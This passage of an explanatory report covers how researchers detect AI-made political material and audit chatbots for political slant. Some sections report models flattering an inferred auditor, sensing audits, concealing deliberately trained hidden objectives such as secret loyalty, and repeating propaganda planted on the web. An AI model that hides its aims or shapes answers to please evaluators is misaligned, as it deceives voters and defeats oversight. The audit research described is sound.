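Private conversations are harder to collect. The Twitter team could retrieve posts because they were public, but a chatbot's answers exist only in the user's account and the company's records. Respondents would have to share their conversations or let the company share them. Many would refuse, and those who agreed might ask different questions once they knew a researcher would read them. However, researchers would get a better measure of exposure, because conversation logs record what each person asked and the answer they received.

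No company could supply the equivalent of Twitter's list, though. Researchers could use that list to tell whether a tweet came from a Russian account, but they would have to judge every chatbot answer for slant, and they would make mistakes. If a chatbot gave all its users the same slant, researchers would also lack a good comparison group, as they do when they study whole elections. They could compare heavy users with light users, but those groups differ in many other ways.

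A more basic problem is that users influence the answers. Russian tweets mostly reached people because somebody they followed had retweeted them. With a chatbot, the user picks the subject and the wording, and the Princeton test before the 2026 midterms suggested that ChatGPT's memory moves its answers slightly towards the user's own party. A voter who is already drifting towards the Republicans might ask friendlier questions about them, get friendlier answers and then vote Republican. Researchers would see slanted answers followed by a changed vote, even if the answers had no effect on her vote. Random assignment avoids this problem, as in experiments that alter the algorithm behind people's feeds.

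The panel would also have to be very large. About 8% of American adults used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterms, so a panel of 1,500 would include about 120 of them. To include as many of these users as the 2016 panel had Twitter users, researchers would need to recruit nearly 19,000 people and persuade them all to share their conversations. With a smaller panel, they could still find out who receives slanted political answers and how often. Tucker likewise considers the lasting value of the Twitter study to be its description of who received the Russian posts.

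## Can AI-made political material and AI-run accounts be detected?

Eady and colleagues could count Russian posts because Twitter had already identified the accounts behind them. Researchers have no similar list for political material made with AI, so they have to judge each text, image or account by its features. They can now estimate fairly well how common AI writing is in a large collection of texts. It is harder to show that a particular person used AI, or that a group of accounts belongs to one operator.

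### How detectors work

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, describe the main kinds of text detector. One is a classifier, a program trained on many examples of human and AI writing. It does well on texts like those examples, but much worse on other subjects, other languages or text from other models.

Another kind measures how predictable a text is. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its sentences tend to surprise another model less than a person's do. The usual measure is perplexity:

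perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(each word, given the words before it))

N is the number of words, and p is the probability a reference model assigns to each word. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text, but the figure depends on the choice of reference model, and people also write predictable sentences, especially in campaign biographies.

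Some detectors make small changes to a text and check how these affect the probability a language model assigns to it. A model's own wording is usually close to the most probable version, so almost any change makes it less probable. This method works less well after someone has edited the text. RAIDAR instead asks a language model to rewrite the text and measures how much the text changes, since models tend to alter AI writing less than human writing. The result depends partly on how the researcher words the request.

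Image detectors look for visual mistakes or for statistical patterns in the pixels. Newer image generators make fewer mistakes, and platforms can destroy the patterns when they compress an image. Researchers can also ask a general-purpose AI model whether an image looks AI-made.

Short texts are hard for every method to classify because they contain little evidence. Mixed authorship is also a problem, because a speech that a candidate drafts and a chatbot polishes may have no correct label. People who disguise AI text can lower the detection rate further.

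### Why it is easier to estimate a share than to accuse an author

Suppose Harwick's newspaper receives 10,000 online comments about the race for mayor, and AI wrote 2% of them. The editor has a detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Human-written | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
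| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

People wrote 98 of the 278 flagged comments, or about 35%. The detector rarely flags a comment written by a person, but there are so many of these comments that the mistakes add up. If the editor published the names of everyone whose comment was flagged, she would falsely accuse 98 people.

She can still work out how many comments came from AI. The flagged share is the AI texts caught plus the human texts wrongly flagged, which rearranges to:

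true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

An editor who knows how often a detector makes each kind of mistake can estimate the share of material that is AI-made without knowing which flags are wrong. If the detector flags 2.78% of all material, catches 90% of what is AI-made and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the estimated share is (2.78% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 2%.

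The editor does need accurate error rates, though. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of Harwick's human-written comments, it would flag 3.76% of all the comments. If she still believed the false-positive rate was 1%, she would estimate an AI share of 3.1%, about one and a half times the real share. The same error distorts the estimate more when AI texts are rarer.

If a detector flags most of an author's many texts, that is stronger evidence that the author used AI than a single flagged text. But the detector's errors may not be independent, because it can repeatedly wrongly flag a person who writes in a stiff, formal style.

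### What candidates published

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, applied detectors to American campaign material from 2023 to 2025. They started with 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office and obtained website text from 6,511, X images from 1,906, X posts long enough to test from 696, and emails from 289. For text, they used Pangram, a commercial detector that scores each sample from 0 (no AI help) to 1 (entirely AI). For images, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which gave a yes or no.

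They combined the results into a score for each campaign, which they call magnitude:

magnitude = (texts ÷ all items) × average text score + (images ÷ all items) × share of images flagged

Longer texts count for more in the average. For example, a campaign with 10 texts averaging 0.2 and 30 images, three of them flagged, would score 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.125. The second measure, modality, is the same calculation done separately for websites, X and emails.

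The detectors flagged 7.6% of 29,996 texts and 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-made. For text, the rate was 8.2% on X, 7.5% on websites and 3.7% in emails. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite independent evaluations in which Pangram rarely flagged human writing. If Pangram catches 90% of AI texts, the true share is 7.4% if it wrongly flags 1% of human-written campaign texts, but only about 3% if it wrongly flags 5%.

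The image figure is much weaker. The team tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images that an earlier study had labelled, half of them as AI-made. Non-AI images that the model wrongly flagged made up 5.2% of the whole sample. Only half of the sample was non-AI images, so the false-positive rate was about 10%. By the same reasoning, the model caught about 67% of the AI-made images.

The detector had a 10% false-positive rate in the test, so it should have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if none were AI-made, but it flagged only 6.1%. Its false-positive rate on the campaign images must therefore have been lower, but nobody knows how much lower. Nearly 8% of the images would be AI-made if the rate was 1%, and almost none if it was 6%. Gueorguieva and colleagues call their measures a lower bound on actual AI use, which is true only if false positives are rare.

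The rise over time is more believable than the level, because a steady false-positive rate adds about the same number of wrong flags each year. Average magnitude for state house candidates was 0.055 in 2023, 0.057 in 2024 and 0.076 in 2025. For state senate candidates, it was 0.024, 0.055 and 0.089 in the same years. The increases from 2024 to 2025 were statistically significant for both groups and for the US House, where the average more than doubled to 0.135. But the US House had only 12 candidates in 2025, all in special elections, compared with 870 in 2024.

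The state figures also compare different places, since 44 states held regular legislative elections in 2024 and only two did in 2025. But most of the candidates with a score had no images from X in the data, so their scores depend on the better detector. AI use probably rose, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

Hardly any candidates disclosed using AI. The researchers found one website stating that some of its content came from AI. They also checked 505 X posts with flagged images by hand and found no disclosures, though some of those images may not have been AI-made and so had nothing to disclose.

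Spending reports did little to fill the gap. The team matched 129 candidates in the data to reported payments for AI tools, and the detectors found no AI material from about half of them. Most of the payments were for tools that help with outreach or logistics, which may leave no trace in published material.

### Did state laws make a difference?

From 2019 to 2025, 26 states enacted laws that ban some AI-made election material or require a label on it. According to the abstract of the candidate study, candidates in those states "do not produce measurably less" AI material than candidates elsewhere. The results in the body of the paper are less uniform.

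Gueorguieva and colleagues compared AI use by candidates who ran under such a law with use by candidates from the same state before it took effect, and by candidates elsewhere in the same year. For all offices together, the difference was −0.018 on a transformed scale (95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023). Federal candidates used slightly less AI under a law (−0.035, 95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.005), while state and municipal candidates showed no clear difference. In a separate regression without the before-and-after comparison, candidates instead used about 6% more AI under labelling laws and 15% more under bans.

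The federal result is based on very little evidence. Researchers can compare candidates before and after a law only if the state held federal elections both before and after it. But 938 of the 956 federal candidates the study set out to cover ran in 2024, so the estimate must rely heavily on a handful of special elections.

The paper cautions that these differences aren't evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Total AI use is also a poor test of such laws, because most cover only "materially deceptive" material, often only in the last months before a vote. A law could stop every deceptive image in a state and barely change the number of policy pages written with a chatbot's help.

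### Counting advertisements

The candidate study left out video. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks American political advertising, has counted AI-made ads on television and online.

| Count published in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
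| October | 220 | more than $137 million | over 70% |

The May disclaimer figure comes from Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the October details come from Rogelberg's (2026) *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. After the election, Deck's (2026) *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* gave a final total, credited to Poynter. Wesleyan had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns, and better searching can't plausibly account for most of a rise that large.

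To find AI ads for *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project staff followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looked for AI visuals in the ads they were already tracking. When coders flagged an ad, the team had to confirm it in a second check. The spending figures are estimates from AdImpact, an advertising data firm.

The group calls its count an underestimate, since coders can't spot a script written by a chatbot or a realistic AI-generated background. The dollar figure could still overstate AI's role, because it includes the whole cost of running an ad even when AI supplied only a shot of a handshake.

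The method also affects the other percentages. Ads with a disclaimer are easier to find, so the true share without one is probably higher than 70%. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads in the October count and 88% of the spending, but the count includes only AI that people could see or that a sponsor or reporter had mentioned. If Democratic campaigns used AI mainly for scripts, the count would miss it.

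### Labels and watermarks

Viewers may not realize that an ad is AI-made even when it is labeled. The Express Tribune (2026) describes a Republican ad in which an AI-made version of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, recited social media posts he had written years earlier. The words "AI-generated" appeared in a corner in easy-to-miss type. A coder who records only whether an ad has a label would count this ad as disclosing its use of AI. Candidates also have a reason to keep labels small or leave them out. In an experiment that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, voters who saw an AI disclosure found the candidate less authentic and less trustworthy.

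A watermark is a hidden signal that a model adds as it produces a text or image. In one method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model favours words from one half. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured half. In a 200-word text without the watermark, about 100 should. If 130 do, the odds of that happening by chance are less than one in 50,000.

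A watermark can be much stronger evidence about a single text's origin than a detector's score. However, the developer has to build it in, and rewriting the text can weaken it. Icard and colleagues consider watermarks unsuitable for catching hostile operators, who can choose a model without one. Although a watermark shows that AI was involved, a text without one may still be AI-written.

### Mistakes that operators leave in the text

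Operators sometimes carelessly publish text that is better evidence of AI use than any detector could provide. Icard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites linked to a pro-Russian operation. They used another AI model to search the articles for leftover instructions and found some on 50 of the sites. One article included the model's ten-point checklist, which marked as done condemning President Macron, removing references to other media and writing positively about Putin. The checklist reveals the operator's purpose as well as the use of AI.

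The search found 115 articles containing the model's comments on its own task, 81 containing its claims to invented expertise, and 42 containing stray English. Together these are only 9% of the articles. Some of the stray English is weak evidence of AI use, since a line inviting readers to subscribe could come from an ordinary website template. The researchers also found that nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a sample from French newspapers. This repetition links articles to each other but doesn't show that AI wrote them, because human propagandists also copy text.

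*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used similar leaks to study what happened when a propaganda site switched to AI. The site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian operation that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. The researchers had downloaded nearly everything on the site before the exposure, and they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

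Until 20 September 2023, every story on the site was copied from elsewhere, with at most a few names replaced. From that day the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories on other sites. One of the first new articles included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The researchers could therefore identify the exact day the site switched to AI without using a detector.

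The researchers then compared the site before and after it started using AI. With AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. They chose that period because the site had slowed down in the two months just before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the change. A measure of how many topics each article touched on rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Coverage of guns and crime also grew, even after the researchers adjusted for news about the wars in Ukraine and Israel. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones.

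The main weakness is that the study covers only one site and has no comparison site. Wack and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that the site's operators received more money or staff in the same month. The site also began taking stories from Fox News and Russian state media, which cover more subjects than its earlier sources. The researchers argue that AI made this possible because it could translate the stories or add the desired slant. That is plausible, but comparing the site with a similar one that never adopted AI would have been a much better test.

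### Accounts that act together

Fake accounts are often easier to find as a group than one at a time. Investigators record what each account posts, when it posts, and whom it follows. They link two accounts if both repeatedly share the same unusual phrase, picture or web address within a short time of each other. Then they look for clusters with far more links than users acting independently would have.

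Coincidental matches between accounts are more common than they seem, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. Among 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, so a match with a one-in-a-million chance for any given pair would turn up about 50 times.

Real supporters can look coordinated too. In Romania, TikTok examined accounts that had used a pro-Georgescu hashtag and judged that 94% of them were not part of a fake network. If TikTok was right, the hashtag alone was poor evidence that an account belonged to one.

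Programs that try to identify individual bots have a poor record too. Botometer, which many researchers used on Twitter, scored accounts on features such as how often they posted and whom they followed. When critics ran it on members of Congress and other people known to be real, it gave many of them high bot scores. Bots are usually a minority of accounts, so even a modest false-positive rate produces many wrong accusations, as it did with Harwick's comments. Looking for automation can also miss covert accounts run by people. Even a perfect bot detector could have classified Internet Research Agency employees as human, because they typed their posts themselves.

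AI removes some of the clues that reveal coordination. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a 2023 report, describes fake journalists run by Russian military intelligence. They began to plagiarise one another, and an editor who noticed started an investigation. A language model can give every persona its own wording at almost no cost, but the French sites show that some operators still recycle text.

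Unusual consistency may be a newer sign that a persona is AI-run. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested whether small models that people can run on their own computers could keep up invented characters. The personas expressed themselves very consistently across different contexts, which makes them useful for a long campaign but might also help investigators recognise them. Whether this would work on a real platform depends on how much ordinary users vary, since many people also post the same opinions in the same tone every day.

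Researchers can now watch large numbers of AI accounts interact on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) examines political propaganda in 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments by 93,713 agents. Knowing that an account is AI-run doesn't help identify propagandists there. Researchers also can't use the data to estimate how often a detector would wrongly flag human users.

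If AI agents like those that Iran and China reportedly used each write new text and choose when to post it, outsiders can no longer detect them by looking for shared wording or suspicious timing. The remaining evidence would mainly be the technical records that platforms hold.

### AI use is not evidence of deceit or effect

An AI detector can't determine whether material is deceptive. In the Republican committee's ad, an AI version of Talarico spoke words he had really written, while in one by his opponent, Ken Paxton, an AI version of him delivered a monologue that Rogelberg describes as fabricated. A perfect detector would flag both ads. It would not flag most of the deceptive articles on the Burke Institute's website, because the operators had copied them from other publications.

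Many people who use AI for propaganda do so openly. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues studied creators of political content in India and people who work against propaganda in Taiwan. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce their legal risk, and wanted to persuade people more than to deceive them. Those in Taiwan worried about deception, but also that propagandists were making certain opinions look more common than they were, which a campaign could do using only true statements.

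The amount of AI material does not show how many people it influenced. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* calls the evidence so far inconclusive. It cites one study in which personalised AI messages were more persuasive, and the DC Weekly study, in which AI articles were about as persuasive as the earlier articles.

DC Weekly also shows why counting AI articles can be misleading. Most of its thousands of articles probably served to make the site look like a real newspaper. The operation aimed to spread a much smaller number of invented stories, including one that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of Congress repeated that story.

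## Can outsiders find a hidden political slant in a chatbot?

Outsiders can check whether a chatbot's answers favour one political side by auditing it, which means asking it planned questions and scoring the answers. Audits work fairly well for a slant that runs through most political answers, but much less well for one that somebody has confined to a few users, topics or dates. Detectors of AI writing don't help here, because everybody already knows that AI wrote the answers.

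### Questionnaires measure the asker as well as the chatbot

The simplest audit is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people, such as the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. Most models come out left of centre. But the questionnaire makes the model choose from fixed answers, which real users rarely ask it to do. In a 2024 study, Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently when they could reply in their own words, and that small changes in the wording of the prompt also changed their answers.

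Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a deeper problem, which is that models adapt their answers to suit whoever they think is asking. They put three questionnaires to six leading models and varied only what the models were told about the person asking. The table shows the results for the 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree most.

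| Stated identity of the asker | Share of questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models gave almost the same answers to an asker who claimed to be a university researcher as to one who stated no identity. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the unidentified asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also judged that this person wanted to hear the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models usually score as left-leaning partly because they tailor their answers to please an imagined academic.

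That is plausible, but, as they acknowledge, a model's account of its answers is weak evidence of what produced them. The Republican prompt ("As a conservative Republican, I want your view") is also slightly ambiguous, because a model could take it as a request to answer like a Republican.

The swing is far smaller in ordinary use. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's test of people's own ChatGPT accounts, memory changed the slant by only about a tenth of a point on a scale from −3 to +3. Few people state their party before every question, so this test better reflects what voters read.

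### From a paired prompt to a score

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a method in which an auditor asks a model to do the same task from two opposing political sides and compares the quality of the responses. The auditor doesn't ask for the model's opinion. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives an example using the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. One prompt asks the model to argue that the act strengthens health care, and the other asks it to argue that the act weakens it.

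Suppose the model writes three paragraphs full of statistics for the act and four thin bullet points against it. A second AI model, the grader, reads both and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the pair's score depends on the probability the grader gives to "similarly helpful". If the grader puts 62% on A, 5% on B and 33% on "similarly helpful", the pair fails because 33% is below the 50% threshold. The model's final score is the share of the 1,350 pairs that pass.

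In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 98.3% without any added instructions, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor.

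These scores measure unequal treatment, but they don't show which side it favours. Sonnet 4.5 failed about 81 pairs, and its score would be 94% whether all 81 favoured Democrats or half favoured each party. The threshold can also hide a small, steady lean. If the grader always put 55% on "similarly helpful", 40% on the liberal answer and 5% on the conservative one, the model would score 100%.

Auditors looking for slant should therefore also count how many failures favour each side. If the direction were random, about 32 to 49 of the 81 failures would favour a given side 95% of the time, so 60 would be strong evidence of a lean. Outsiders can do this themselves because Anthropic has released its prompts and the grader's instructions.

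Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. But when most pairs pass, graders often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two graders scored only 0.55. They differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a vague remark that the issue was complex, where Claude required an argument.

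OpenAI tests how a model reacts to loaded questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, running from an angry liberal wording through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. A grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying it;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully;
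- refusing to answer without good reason.

The evaluation gives a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst score was 0.138. Angry liberal prompts made the answers less balanced than angry conservative prompts did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's real answers, including recipes and computer code, show any sign of political bias. If 5% of the answers were about politics, up to 0.2% of those could be biased under this estimate. Up to 100,000 of every billion answers overall could be biased. The test also leaves out web search, which supplies much of what chatbots tell voters about current candidates.

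### Asking voters, and asking for a vote

Human judges can replace the AI grader. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two co-authors had Americans of both parties rate chatbots' answers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the raters overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the models' instructions produced answers that more raters trusted. Such ratings are a good measure of whether the public finds a chatbot fair, but a poor way to find hidden slant, which works best when readers don't notice it.

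Outsiders also can't rely on a chatbot's marketing to identify its political slant. In a Washington Post test described by Digital Trends, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

Companies train their models to avoid telling people how to vote. This limits a test that otherwise seems easy to score, because an answer either names a party or doesn't. In the Princeton test, ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both times with its memory switched on. One of the two went to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy.

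A chatbot that declines at first may give voting advice if the user persists. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* describes a Los Angeles voter whose first request Claude declined. When she then asked for progressive groups' views and strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor. An audit that stopped at the first refusal would record no advice. Insisting on a name, as in the test where Grok and GPT made opposite picks in nearly 500 races, produces answers that most users never ask for. Some chatbots recommend candidates with little pressing. The campaign group Ekō found four that recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

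Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority built voter profiles from the parties' positions in two established Dutch voting guides and asked four chatbots which party suited each profile. The right answer was the party the profile came from. But in 56% of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even for profiles that matched their positions exactly.

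A left–right average would have missed most of this, because the two favoured parties are on opposite sides and the smaller parties in the centre were disadvantaged. The test can't show why, and the pattern could arise without a political motive. The two parties were prominent in the news, which would make them likely answers for a model trained on a lot of it.

### How often are the answers simply wrong?

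False information can help one side as much as slanted wording can. Audits of accuracy give very different results, mostly because researchers count different things as failures. Kevin Greene of Princeton, whose work Bode and Groome summarise, tested questions about when, where and how to vote. States United's *AI and Elections* covers similar questions in swing states. The company Forum AI had experts judge more than 12,500 answers on politics and news, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author is one of those experts. The lower of the two Forum AI figures comes from Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Anchor Change newsletter also reports a test by the think tank Demos before the Scottish election.

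| Audit | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | a factual error on a basic voting question | 0% |
| Greene | an inaccurate answer on voting procedure or eligibility | about 5–8% |
| Demos | misinformation about three real constituencies | 34% |
| Forum AI | at least one factual error on elections | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | a factual error, bias or a poor choice of source | 90% |

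At least 54 of the 90 points in the last row come from answers with no factual error. Basic accuracy has clearly improved. Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* reports that half of the leading models' election answers were inaccurate in an early 2024 test, whereas even the States United researchers found errors in only 7–8% of answers in autumn 2025. Greene's results were worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so the remaining errors don't affect all voters equally.

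Omissions may now matter more than factual errors. ChatGPT made no factual errors in the second States United test, but it left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Researchers could check whether these omissions consistently hurt the same kind of candidate.

A company can unintentionally ruin an audit by changing its product during the study. The States United researchers also tried to find out whether Google's AI treats people who browse election-denying websites differently, but around 2 February 2026 Google began replacing its written election answers with bare lists of links. All 79 answers to the account with a history of visiting such sites came after that change, so the researchers could not check whether the wording was slanted.

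### Who decides what neutral means?

Auditors have to choose a baseline because there is no agreed neutral answer. Suppose Harwick's next election has three candidates, polling at 55%, 40% and 5%. A chatbot that gives each a third of its answer would pass a test for equal treatment but fail one based on polling, because it gives the weakest candidate far more attention than her support would justify. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) tests answers against both an even split and outside benchmarks that include polls and election results.

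Companies choose different standards, with Anthropic aiming for even-handedness between viewpoints and OpenAI for objectivity. Fortune (2025) describes the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", and in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Conservatives who complain that chatbots lean left by default have evidence from both questionnaires and users' ratings.

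The case against balance is that it can favor whichever side makes more false claims. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that misinformation is more common on the American right, so a model that treats both sides alike may mislead its users. They cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. If one candidate falsely says a hospital is closing and the other says it isn't, an answer that gives both claims equal weight is balanced but misleading.

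But that argument applies only to questions of fact. A model can't look up whether a tax is fair, and somebody has to choose which true statements go into the training material. A model can also favour a party while saying only true things, by emphasising facts that embarrass the party's opponent. It makes sense to score accuracy where a fact can be checked and balance where the dispute is about values, and to publish the two scores separately. Many questions involve both facts and values, so people will still argue about where to draw the line.

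Auditors can often look for covert influence without settling what a neutral description would be, by comparing a chatbot's answers with one another. If it describes the same candidate more warmly to users in Ohio than to users in Texas, or in October than in September, the difference needs explaining.

### What repeated audits reveal

To measure how a chatbot's answers change, researchers must collect them as they appear. In 2024 a team at MIT put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November and collected over 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) explains that the team kept the questions fixed to avoid hunting for prompts that produced the worst behaviour. A fixed list makes answers from different months comparable, but it leaves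 out any issue that arises late in the campaign.

The AI Watchman project, which Metaxa and Engler describe, asks chatbots about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill to restrict abortion pills, GPT-5 began refusing more questions about abortion, then returned to its normal rate a week later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Some of these jumps will be due to chance. Checking 300 topics every week produces 15,600 comparisons a year, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 780 of them even if nothing had changed. A jump that lasts, or that appears in several related questions, is better evidence of a real change.

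Grok is the clearest case of a change that outsiders could trace. In July 2025, its answer to what most threatened Western civilisation was misinformation. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day it was low birth rates. The New York Times then tested successive versions of Grok with 41 standard political questions. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

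That last result seems to contradict Timoneda, whose scripted conversations showed that the July release no longer agreed with liberals about abortion. The results probably differ because the newspaper used a questionnaire that gave Grok no information about the user, whereas Timoneda measured whether Grok agreed with users who had already revealed their politics. A company could change one of these behaviors without changing the other.

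Because xAI publishes Grok's instructions, outsiders could also compare the dates of the shifts with the dates of edits to those instructions. They had dated answers, dated instructions and an owner who announced what he wanted, all of which auditors usually lack.

### A slant that appears in one conversation in a thousand

Someone who wanted to hide a slant would have little reason to put it in every answer. They could limit it to users in one swing state, questions about one candidate, or the last week before the vote.

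Suppose one political conversation in a thousand is slanted and an auditor samples conversations at random. The chance that a sample of n contains no slanted conversations is 0.999ⁿ, which is 61% for 500 conversations and 37% for 1,000. The auditor needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Averaging the answers doesn't help, because even if each slanted answer is three points off centre, the average moves by only 0.003 points.

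She also has to recognise the slanted answers. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of fair answers would flag about 30 of the 3,000, along with the three slanted ones. She can separate them by repeating every flagged conversation under the same conditions, since a real conditional slant should recur and most false flags won't. If one in 1,000 conversations is slanted and voters hold 100 million political conversations with the chatbot, 100,000 of them are slanted.

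The calculation assumes that the sample resembles real use, which it often doesn't. The MIT team's 16 million answers would include about 16,000 slanted ones if the slant appeared at random, but none if it appeared only in the private accounts of people in Michigan. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten kinds of user, 50 states, 150 topics and 30 dates already make 2.25 million. Auditors do better to guess where a slant would be useful, such as in a close Senate race, and test those cases thoroughly. Real users' accounts are valuable because a model may detect an audit, as the models did when they identified the questionnaire's author as an academic.

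Researchers have practised looking for hidden aims in models deliberately trained to have them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed, non-political aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which like the public could only talk to the model, failed. With only one model and four teams, the study shows that such audits can succeed, but not how often they would.

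*AuditBench* (2026) is slightly more encouraging for outsiders. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and don't disclose it when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that put many varied questions to the model, which require no inside access. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and it did much worse with models trained most carefully not to reveal their behaviour. In all this work somebody knew there was a hidden behaviour to find, whereas an auditor of a commercial chatbot doesn't know whether there is one. If she finds no slant in a representative sample of 3,000 answers, she can only report that up to about one in a thousand of the chatbot's answers could still be slanted.

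### When the slant comes from the web

Outsiders can also slant a chatbot without altering the model itself, by filling the web with material that it will draw on. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* calls this "generative engine optimization" and quotes a policy analyst who sees campaigns shaping their material so that AI models are more likely to use it. Much of this is ordinary publicity, and some campaigns have begun publishing more bullet points because chatbots seem more likely to use them.

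The best-known covert attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are clumsy and attract few human readers, so the researchers suspect they are meant for AI.

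Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims differ sharply. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 of these claims, and they repeated them in 33% of answers. That summer, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of 416 answers repeated disinformation, and 8% cited Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed.

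Both results can be right. NewsGuard used only claims known to come from the network, and some of its prompts assumed that the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. The academics asked about a broader mixture and found that Pravda sites turned up mainly on subjects about which reliable sources had published little. If chatbots repeated 60% of claims that only the network had covered and 2% of those that real newspapers had also covered, a test in which half the claims were of the first kind would give a rate of 31%, and one in which one in 20 were would give 4.9%. Neither figure is the share of ordinary users who receive Russian propaganda, which depends on how often people ask about such obscure claims.

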